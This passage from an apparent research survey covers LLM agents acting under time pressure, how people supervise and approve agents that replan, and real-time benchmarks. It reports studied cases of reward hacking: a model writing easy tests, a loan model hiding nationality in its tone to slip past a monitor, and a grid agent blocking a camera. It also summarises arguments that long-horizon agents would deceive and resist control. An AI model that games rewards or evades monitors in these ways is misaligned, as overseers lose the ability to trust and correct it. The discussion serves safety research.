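At 400 tokens, S1 did about as well as the fully trained agent. Training can therefore teach a model to work within a limit, but a tight fixed limit causes problems. On the new Frogger task at 50 tokens, S1 made a fatal move in 76% of games. The synchronous agent never made one but lost every game because a car hit it while it was reasoning. The fully trained agent made a fatal move in 12% of games, reasoned for too long in 19%, and won the remaining 69%.

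AgileThinker did much worse here than in Wen and colleagues' tests, averaging only 18% of the available reward on new tasks. Schneider and colleagues attribute this partly to its fixed division between thinking and acting. But Wen and colleagues also used the much larger DeepSeek models, and their shortest interval, 4,000 tokens, was ten times the longest one here. A reactive thread that works best with 2,000 tokens or more can't do the same job in 50. Both of AgileThinker's threads also started from a model that had practiced only in paused games, while the winning agent had practiced against the clock. The result favors training for small models in very fast games, but it doesn't show that training would beat AgileThinker with large models and longer intervals.

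The study used one small model in simple games. Each training run ended at the same speed as the later test, so it is unclear how such an agent would cope if the environment suddenly sped up. The gradual method also requires control over the environment's clock during training, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Threads that share a memory

When one thread writes text for another, the second has to process that text before using it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents AsyncLLM, a system that avoids this step. It runs several copies of one model and lets them read parts of each other's internal memory, so each copy can follow the others' progress as it happens. The system needs no further training.

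Their monitoring agent reads the logs of a running computer system and looks for problems such as a program that keeps taking up more memory. A quick check picks out log entries that deserve attention, a background thread reasons about them, and another check watches that reasoning for a conclusion. They tested it on 34 tasks against agents that did one thing at a time:

| Agent (Qwen3.6-35B) | Correct | Rounds of computation |
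|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 62% | 8,452 |
| Can answer after any part of the log | 47% | 6,641 |
| Skips parts that seem unimportant | 26% | 3,686 |
| AsyncLLM | 56% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM solved only two fewer tasks than the most accurate agent and used less than half as many rounds. On average, it answered after seeing 55% of the events. It saved more time than computation, because one round can produce a token for each active thread. About two threads were active on average, so the total number of tokens was probably similar.

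Extra threads don't stop an agent from reasoning about irrelevant problems. The researchers had to tell every agent to consider only problems with resource use. Without that instruction, the model reasoned about unrelated issues, fell behind the log and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right.

The same approach worked in two scenarios from the video game Doom, where a background thread chose a course of action and a faster thread turned it into moves. The agent reacted much sooner than one that reasoned before each move, and kept the benefit of the reasoning. When the model designed its own threads, it did well in one scenario but worse in the other. Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast thread may take a harmful action before a slower one can stop it.

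### Learning how long to wait

Many agents spend most of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyzed 35,037 sessions of agents in everyday use, and in the median session the model and its tools were running for only 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the agents were waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or further instructions. Token counts don't measure this waiting, so *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that developers should tie an agent's thinking to clock time, and trains agents to take clock time into account.

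An agent that checks a slow process too often fills its context with useless reports, while one that checks too rarely loses time. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, asked models to predict how long to sleep after starting a job on a simulated cluster of computers. Three kinds of job took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The researchers scored each attempt as

$$N \cdot \exp\left(\frac{T_{\text{confirm}} - T_{\text{true}}}{T_{\text{true}}}\right)$$

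where $N$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{true}}$ is when the job finished and $T_{\text{confirm}}$ is when the agent found out. The best possible score is 1. If a job takes 50 seconds, a single check after 60 scores 1.22, while checks after 45 and 55 seconds score 2.21. The formula therefore favors long waits. It would suit a slow software update, but not a fire alarm.

After each of 12 rounds, the model was told how long it had taken and how often it had checked. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them, while GPT-5.1 predicted well from the start. Qwen3-next always slept for 60 seconds, which scores 1.10 for a 55-second job but 2.04 for a 35-second one, and would fail if the jobs got slower. The prompt included advice to start with a long wait and gradually shorten it, so the improvement is only partial evidence that the models worked out how to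 adapt.

An agent doesn't have to predict the wait if a cheap program can watch for the change. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, gave agents 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as applying for a job when a suitable one appears. Some agents could only sleep for a chosen time. Others had a tool that compared the page with its earlier version every second and consulted the model only when something new appeared. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4:

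| | Sleep, tasks up to 10 minutes | Watch for change, up to 10 minutes | Sleep, up to 40 minutes | Watch for change, up to 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

The sleeping agent often slept for only five or ten seconds, which made it quick to react but expensive, and it sometimes gave up before anything had happened. But in the ten-minute tests it succeeded more often on tasks that required actions such as opening messages (60% against 50%), possibly because the watching tool detected only changes on the current page.

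### Choosing a design

The first option is to shorten the reasoning, which suits tasks where a good action is easy to find and each delay does harm. A designer can also use a smaller model or store its numbers less precisely, as Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*. In a simulated stock market that gave faster traders better prices, they sped up a 14B model from 801 to 713 milliseconds, and its daily return rose from 23% to 27%. Speeding it up further to 623 milliseconds made it less accurate and cut the return to 13%. A 7B model lost money at every speed they reported. In a fighting game, by contrast, a 3B model did best. A smaller one responded faster but fought worse, and the game couldn't process more than about five actions a second anyway.

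The market simulation extends the evidence beyond games, but it used one day's prices for two stocks, and its very high returns suggest it was far from realistic. Real high-frequency traders decide in microseconds, which leaves no time for a language model to reason. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes systems in which a fast policy handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model.

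Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found that telling a model to hurry could reduce its accuracy on difficult mathematics and programming problems by up to 30%, often because it abandoned its reasoning almost at once. When they instead forced the model to stop and answer, its accuracy was generally higher the longer it had already reasoned, much as with an anytime algorithm. But after an early stop on a hard problem, the model sometimes continued reasoning inside its answer, which could become ten times as long.

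The second option, running the reasoning in parallel, fits when something has to act before the plan is ready and the plan will still be useful afterward. The system-log experiment is the best evidence for this outside games. An agent can also do extra reasoning while it acts and waits for the result, as in *Second Thought* (2026). But *AsyncTool* (2026) found that agents performed clearly worse when they had to handle several tasks at once with delayed tool results.

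If a change affects only part of the problem, the program can interrupt the model's reasoning with an update. Wu and colleagues changed problems while models were solving them and found that accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The models often doubted the update and carried on with the original problem. To counter this, the researchers added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the update. This worked on easier mathematics problems and helped on harder ones. Finishing the interrupted reasoning also usually took fewer tokens than starting again. But the same sentence could make a false update more convincing, so the program should add it only to updates from a trusted source. The study tested single problems with one update each, and an agent in a busy environment may receive many.

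An agent that will face similar situations repeatedly can prepare its responses in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. One instruction was that Mario has to release the jump button before he can jump again. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six kinds of game. The gain depended on practice. After one round, Jev scored 13.08 with instructions based only on recorded failures and 19.35 with instructions that both models had tested.

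The same instructions roughly doubled the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, but about four fifths of that gain came from a single game. This kind of preparation requires an environment the agent can reset, which rules out many physical tasks.

Prepared code needs no model call at each step, but it can omit something important. In Wen and colleagues' tests, some of the code looked only five moves ahead in Snake, and in Overcooked it left the cook standing with an onion when every pot was full. Outside games, the page-watching tool in SentinelBench is a simple prepared response, and it worked well when the designer knew what kind of change to look for.

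The last option is to slow the environment down. This makes sense when the agent can hold something still without much inconvenience to others, and it lets a slow but capable model use its full ability, as GPT-6.1-sol did when the games paused. There is little direct evidence from outside games, but even a short hold can leave time for a lot of reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that reserves a ticket for ten minutes can generate 30,000 tokens before it has to decide. A coding agent can similarly work on its own copy of a file, though it still has to check what its colleagues have changed before merging.

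## Predicting and supervising an agent that keeps replanning

An agent that can change course at any moment often copes best with a volatile environment, but the people working around it need to predict what it will do. With a hospital courier robot, a nurse wants to know when it will arrive, a porter which corridor it will use, and a technician beside it whether it is about to move. Shortening the robot's commitment length can make one of these predictions easier and another harder.

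### The next action, the route and the outcome

Suppose the robot is taking a blood sample to the laboratory and passes three junctions. At each junction it can go left or right, and either corridor takes four minutes. Beds block each corridor 20% of the time, independently of the others, and a robot that enters a blocked corridor waits five minutes. One version of the robot commits to the left corridors in advance. Another looks down both corridors at every junction and goes right only if the left one is blocked and the right one is clear.

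| | Commits to the left corridors | Replans at every junction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the route is left, left, left | 100% | 59% |
| Chance of arriving within 12 minutes | 51% | 88% |

Replanning makes the outcome more predictable and the route less so, because the robot changes its route to protect its arrival time.

The rest of the replanning robot's route depends on things it hasn't observed yet, but its next action depends on what it observes now. A supervisor who can see both corridors and knows the robot's rule would therefore always predict the next action correctly. A supervisor in a distant office would expect the robot to go left at the next junction and would be right 84% of the time.

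The most important thing to predict depends on where harm could occur. If only the arrival time matters, the nurse can ignore the route. If a corridor runs through an isolation ward, the hospital may want to fix the route and accept more late samples. Replanning doesn't always make the outcome more predictable. If a robot keeps switching between two almost equally good destinations, its route, destination and arrival time are all hard to predict.

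### How consistent language-model agents are

An LLM agent doesn't follow a simple rule that a supervisor could learn, so researchers estimate its predictability by giving it the same task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of 15 models five times on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

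They measured the consistency of outcomes as the average of $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is predictable.

For the route, they compared the mix of action types and their order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that performs three types of action on some attempts but only refunds the customer on others, so its mix is inconsistent. Suppose instead that an agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the booking, reads the refund policy and pays. If it swaps the two middle steps on the next run, the mix scores 1 because it is identical, but the order scores 0.5 because two of the four positions have changed.

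The models were much more consistent in which actions they took than in when they took them. They also often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Models that reason at length were generally more reliable than those that don't, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem.

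The tasks were the same on every run, so most of this variation wasn't the useful kind that the replanning robot shows. A supervisor who sees an agent take a new route can't assume it has responded to a change. Token counts also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes it harder to predict when an agent will finish.

### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Deliberation time may also affect how predictable an agent is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part:

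$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose one courier robot arrives ten minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. Its error is 100 + 25 = 125, and its error-incoherence is 0.2. Another robot is one minute late on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. Its error is 1 + 9 = 10, and its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second robot is more punctual and easier to predict, even though its error-incoherence is far higher, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error.

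Hägele and colleagues generally asked each model the same question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but they had higher error-incoherence, meaning their errors were harder to anticipate.

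This is not a reason to cut deliberation time. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The difference between naturally long and short runs was much larger than the effect of the budget.

On the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) criticized the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that "incoherence" suggests a confused agent, while a model that almost never errs can score high on this measure. RobertM also thought the paper overstated its evidence that larger models are less coherent, but accepted that its result about task length was real. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and said they had revised their blog post, but they called the link between incoherence and task length "extremely robust".

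*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what causes that link. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument could justify more. Longer runs would then end in a wider range of answers whichever model did the reasoning. The experiments don't rule this out, so the correlation doesn't show that longer thinking causes the inconsistency, though a supervisor can still use it as a rough guide on similar tasks. The tasks also stayed the same while the models worked, so the experiments can't show how reasoning length affects consistency in a volatile environment.

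Averaging several answers reduces variance, the inconsistent part of the error, but not bias. With nine independent answers, the variance falls to a ninth. An agent usually can't do this with actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. Replanning after each observation may be one of them, because the agent can correct an early mistake before later steps build on it, but they didn't test replanning.

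### The argument over long written plans

A supervisor can read a written plan before the agent does anything. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface in which the agent proposes a plan, the user edits it, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. Editing could help when the user knows something the agent doesn't or is better at planning that kind of task. The interface also shows progress by counting completed steps, which may let the user watch less closely. *Magentic-UI* presents both benefits as hypotheses.

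Paglieri and colleagues provide some evidence that people can correct an agent through its plan. They gave their trained 8B agent human-written plans as it played Crafter. One plan was to go east, fight a skeleton and then collect iron. Another was to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone block for the night, which the agent had never done in training. With human plans, the agent finished the game by collecting diamonds, which it never managed alone.

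The agent could be guided this way only after reinforcement learning. The version trained only by imitation followed human plans less reliably and made more mistakes in fights. Editing a plan therefore gives a supervisor control only if the agent has learned to follow plans. The person could also take their time because the game paused between moves. In a game that kept running, the skeleton might have moved before the person finished writing.

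One objection to long plans is that they become outdated. The usual reply is that the agent can revise its plan and ask for approval again, but the revised plan can also become outdated while the supervisor reads it.

Another objection is that a plan may not match what the agent does. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that when a penalty made their agent write fewer plans, the agent did some of its planning inside the network instead, where a supervisor can't read or edit it. They still consider written plans indispensable for control. A designer who penalizes planning to save time may therefore make the agent harder to supervise.

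Supporters of written plans can reply that a mismatch between plan and behavior is useful to a supervisor. If the robot's plan lists ward 3 next and it turns toward ward 7, the supervisor can stop it and find out why. A reactive policy has no written plan to compare against. But a supervisor can only check behavior against what the plan specifies, and almost any route is compatible with a plan to "deliver all parcels."

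The hardest objection to answer is that long plans may lead an agent to take steps that reviewers can't judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought one of its moves was a blunder, and recognized only after the game that it was brilliant. Reviewers would lose moves like that one if they rejected every step that baffled them, but they might let harmful steps through if they accepted such steps.

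However, reviewing one step at a time can miss steps that look harmless separately but do harm together. Suppose the robot asks to borrow a key card at noon and to visit the drug store at midnight. Two reviewers might each approve one request, while someone who saw both in one plan would ask why the robot was going there.

Setting lookahead depth and commitment length separately resolves part of this disagreement. The robot can show its supervisor a ten-stop plan but commit to only the next two. The supervisor sees where the steps are meant to lead, and the robot can still respond to changes. This doesn't help if the supervisor can't tell whether the ten-stop plan is good.

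### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Waiting for approval exposes a plan to change just as thinking does. In the earlier example, the hazard rate of the courier robot's ten-stop plan (the chance per minute that an assumption it needs will fail) was 0.03. If a supervisor takes 20 minutes to approve the plan, the chance that it still holds is

$$e^{-0.03 \times 20} = e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

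Even if the supervisor judges the plan correctly, it will be out of date almost half the time by the time it is approved. If the robot checks the plan after each approval and submits a new one whenever the old one has failed, it will need 1.8 requests on average, or about 36 minutes of waiting, before it can leave with a valid plan.

A plan with fewer assumptions lasts longer. The table assumes that each assumption has a hazard of 0.003 per minute and that they fail independently:

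| What the supervisor approves | Assumptions | Chance it still holds after 20 minutes | Time until the chance falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-stop route | 10 | 55% | 3.5 minutes |
| Two-stop route | 2 | 89% | 18 minutes |
| Limits that depend on one assumption | 1 | 94% | 35 minutes |

The last column comes from solving $e^{-ht} = q$ for the time $t$, where $h$ is the hazard rate and $q$ is the lowest acceptable chance that the plan still holds:

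$$t = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{h}$$

The supervisor's time to answer starts when the robot makes the observations its plan is based on, so each minute of planning leaves the supervisor one minute less. With a ten-stop route and $q = 0.9$, a robot that has planned for one minute needs an answer within two and a half minutes.

### What people who supervise agents do

People tend to approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

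Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops or someone interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction however they were supervised.

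Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% came when the user wanted to change the requirements. The agent couldn't have learned those new requirements by rechecking its files, so its replanning triggers have to include messages from the user.

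The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Such a question lets the user influence the plan without reading all of it. But Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask important ones.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. If the hazard rate were 0.03 per minute, as in the hospital, a plan made at the start of a turn would have a 98% chance of still holding after 45 seconds and a 26% chance after 45 minutes. A programmer's files usually change more slowly, but in a busier environment, a user who approves a plan and comes back 45 minutes later will probably find the agent following a different one.

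Frequent approval requests also lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. He prefers Anthropic's automatic alternative, but points out that it would still have allowed the action in 11% of the cases discussed.

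Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these agents and would have to deal with the friction of required approvals. Its data show what experienced users choose to do, but not whether those choices prevent more harm. Most of the evidence also comes from programming, where people can test the results before using them, which may not be possible when an agent sends payments.

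### Approving an agent that replans

The hazard calculation and the evidence of fatigue both suggest giving fewer approvals and making each one cover more of what matters.

**Approvals should expire.** Otherwise, an agent can carry out an old plan that its supervisor has forgotten. The formula above gives a time limit, but an event can end the approval sooner. If a ward cancels, for example, approval of a route through that ward should lapse at once. The robot then has to replan within the remaining limits or ask again.

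**Where they can, supervisors should approve limits instead of individual steps.** A hospital might let a delivery robot visit any of ten wards, in any order, as long as it stays out of the operating area and returns within 40 minutes. The robot can then replan at every junction without asking for approval. Limits also have to cover combinations of actions. A purchasing agent with a limit of $50 per order and no limit on the total could spend $5,000 in 100 orders.

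Limits can become outdated too. A price limit may become useless after prices rise, and a corridor that was safe in the morning may be unsafe after a spill. Limits usually depend on fewer assumptions than a detailed plan, so they can last longer, but they still need an expiry date.

**The agent should check again just before any irreversible action.** With a hazard of 0.03 per minute, the chance that something changes in the five seconds between a check and an action is 0.25%, compared with 45% after a 20-minute wait. The agent should check that the facts the supervisor relied on still hold and that the approval is still in force. For the most harmful actions, a person should do the check or confirm its result.

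Such checks may not be needed often. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call separately, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several calls. The share could also be much higher for other agents, such as one that sends messages to customers all day.

**The agent should report material changes to its plan.** A change is material if it could alter what the supervisor would decide or what other people have to do. If the robot swaps the order of two nearby wards, it can log the change. If a delivery will be an hour late, it should tell the ward. If its new plan would take it into the operating area, it has to stop and ask, because that exceeds its limits. A notice should state what changed, what the agent now intends to do and when the next irreversible step is due. A supervisor who receives complete new plans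 at every junction will probably stop reading them.

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of which changes are material. An ordinary program can compare the agent's actions with the approved limits and report when many small changes have added up to a large departure from the original plan. Otherwise, ten changes that each add four minutes could make a delivery 40 minutes late without any single change seeming large enough to report.

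These rules also require a safe way to wait. If the robot is in a doorway when its approval expires, it should move aside before it stops. If stopping is dangerous, as it is for a drone in the air, the supervisor has to approve a fallback action in advance.

### Training with a short horizon

Supervision at run time comes too late if training has already taught the agent to get around its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so the agent can learn to take a step now that lets it cheat later. MONA rewards the action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be:

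$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happens after the action.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests, and later for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

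In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to accept them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality.

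The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and score twice. When the overseer's approvals were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with very inaccurate approvals, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to gain by blocking the camera.

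An agent that looks too far ahead can also exploit errors in its reward. This is a different reason for a short horizon from the one in Jiang and colleagues' work on inaccurate models, where a planner that looked too far ahead exploited errors in its model of the world.

MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so AlphaGo's surprising move would have been hard to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose behavior people can no longer judge reliably. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

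The approval also must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the task, the loan model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. This restriction could cause problems in a volatile environment, though none of the three settings tested this. If the hospital moves its laboratory, an overseer who hasn't heard about the move will keep approving steps toward the old one, and the training can't use the failed deliveries to correct those approvals. The overseer therefore needs another source of up-to-date information.

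MONA shortens the horizon an agent is optimized over during training but does not fix its run-time settings. An agent trained this way could still write a 50-step plan and follow it to the end, so its supervisor would still need approvals that expire.

### Whether to restrict long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that supervision will not be enough for the most capable agents. If an agent's objective is to maximize its reward and it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that other long-term planning agents have similar incentives to deceive people and resist control, and they think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents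 and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

This argument still holds when an agent replans often. The robot that checks both corridors at every junction commits to only one corridor at a time, but it still heads for the laboratory. If a supervisor closes a corridor to stop it, the robot will go around. Its ability to get around obstacles makes its outcome predictable, but also makes it harder to stop unless its objective or limits require it to obey the supervisor. A regulator who looks only at commitment length would therefore miss the danger.

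Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the agent to have. If so, the threat that concerns Cohen and colleagues would be less likely. But the evidence comes from models available in mid-2025 and from tasks with clear right answers, so it can't establish how a much more capable agent would behave. Hägele and colleagues also agree that an agent could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its training rewarded. RobertM's objection also applies, because an agent that makes few errors can have high error-incoherence and still pursue its goals effectively.

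A ban also has to define the agents it covers. The number of steps in a written plan would be a poor test, since Paglieri and colleagues' agent could do well while writing fewer plans. A developer could pass it by training the agent to plan without writing anything down, which would leave supervisors with less to inspect. The position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they act on their own, instead of by how much computing power went into them. That would cover both the robot that replans at every junction and the one that follows a fixed route. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as a replacement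 for the person who checks its work.

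## Testing whether an agent plans to the right depth

In most benchmarks for LLM agents, the environment doesn't change while the agent reasons. Such a test would give the same score to two versions of the courier robot that find the same 16-minute route, even if one thinks for five seconds and the other for five minutes. It also wouldn't penalize an outdated plan, because nothing can change between the robot's observation and its first step. A designer who tunes deliberation time on such a test will keep increasing it as long as the plans improve.

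A frozen test is still worth running, because it measures the quality of the plans separately from the agent's speed. Running the same task in real time then shows how much of that quality is lost to delay. The loss can be large enough to reverse a ranking, as it did when Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with the much faster Jev.

### News that arrives in the middle of a task

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that delegate. A main agent divides a task among subagents, which run on the same model, and keeps working until they report. By then it may have written files or run tests that a report makes invalid. Sometimes the report itself is out of date. In one task, the agent has already saved an agreement to buy a cart for $42 when an older offer arrives, and it should leave the agreement unchanged.

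The benchmark came out in October 2026 and has 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight scenarios. A program holds each subagent's report until the task reaches a chosen state or a time limit passes, so that different agents receive the same kind of news at a similar point in their work.

For every task, the researchers wrote an *event response contract*, which the agent never sees. It has five parts:

- $C$: the changes that the news requires
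- $R$: the valid work that the agent should preserve
- $F$: the changes it must not make
- $V$: the checks it has to run after the news arrives
- $O$: the conditions that must hold at the end

The contract doesn't prescribe an order of actions. Each part receives a score from 0 to 1. The process score $P$ is the average over whichever of $C$, $R$, $F$ and $V$ apply, and the outcome score $Q$ is the score for $O$. With one scored event per task, the *Dynamic Replanning Score* of a run is

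$$\text{DRS} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late report added requirements for speed and memory. Terra added them ($C = 1$) and kept the original goals ($R = 1$), but never properly checked the revised proposal ($V = 0$). The contract prohibited nothing, so $P = 2/3$. The final proposal met every condition ($Q = 1$), so the run scored 83.3. Testing only the final proposal would not have revealed the lack of a proper check.

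The table gives the average score of the nine agents in each scenario:

| Scenario | What happens | Average DRS |
|---|---|---|
| Resource stragglers | A key result is late while fewer subagents can run | 60.7 |
| Scope and dependencies | A report widens what the task has to cover | 57.5 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old report arrives after newer information | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | Subagents reach different conclusions | 31.2 |
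| Delayed authority | The authoritative answer arrives after provisional work | 29.1 |
| Partial to complete | Part of a result arrives before the whole | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent fails or declines its part | 12.2 |
| Duplication and replay | The same report arrives twice | 8.6 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, 19.2. The low scores in the bottom row may mean that agents change good work unnecessarily, but an agent also scores zero if it ends the run before the report reaches it. That may happen often with duplicates, since the agent already has what it needs. The scenarios also use different tasks, which makes their scores harder to compare.

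The score seems to measure how models respond to the news. When Zeng and colleagues replayed actions that three of the models had generated without seeing the news, those actions scored between 3.7 and 16.1. The same models scored between 19.2 and 39.7 when they saw it, and recovery programs written for each event scored above 96.

Agents completed fewer tasks when the program delivered reports as they arrived (26.0% on average) than when it held them all until every subagent had finished (29.7%). Each agent had 600 runs per method, so a difference of two or three points for a single agent could easily be chance. But all nine agents did worse when reports arrived one by one, by between 1.0 and 6.0 points. In one failed run, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held half of the required plans, and the shutdown that followed cancelled that subagent. These success rates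 don't account for the time an agent loses by waiting for every report, so they don't show that waiting is better when time is short.

The researchers then told three agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan after every report. This raised their DRS by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%. Replanning more often may not be what these agents most need. In a sample of 106 runs, the most common problem was unreliable checking, such as a test that printed "FAIL" without registering a failure. A new plan is little help to an agent that can't tell whether its work is correct. However, the study doesn't report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans when told to, so the gains may have been small partly because the agents ignored the instruction.

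*Async-RBench* is a better test of what triggers an agent to replan than of how long it deliberates. The timing of its reports depends mostly on progress through the task, so an agent that reasons for longer before each response hardly falls behind.

### Deadlines that pass during reasoning

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, penalizes slow reasoning. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a cab service, and its clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one time-sensitive task, the agent messages colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. A program compares every action that changes something with a solution prepared by people, and checks whether the action came within the allowed time.

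The table compares the time-sensitive tasks with "execution" tasks, in which the agent has to carry out a long series of changes in the right order:

| Model | Execution | Time-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |
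| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 5.8% |

As GPT-5 reasoned more, it got better at execution but worse at meeting deadlines. With high reasoning, it had the best overall score of any model, but GPT-4o, which scored near the bottom overall, beat it on the time-sensitive tasks.

To separate delay from difficulty, Froger and colleagues repeated these tasks in an "instant" mode, where generating text took no simulated time. The success rate rose from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Delay therefore explains about a third of GPT-5's failures, since it still failed the other two thirds of the tasks in instant mode. Some tasks also needed several actions within a short time, which was hard for an agent that could make only one tool call at a time.

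Extended thinking didn't hurt Claude Sonnet 4. The model generated more tokens per step but took fewer steps, so a test that recorded only tokens per step would have overstated how slow it was.

As of June 2026, the newest submission to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was from September 2025. That submission, DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, scored 1.9% on the time-sensitive tasks, where the highest score was still 8.5%. Current models may do much better, though GPT-6.1-sol's low scores in games that kept running while it reasoned suggest that slow reasoning is still a problem.

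### What time horizons measure

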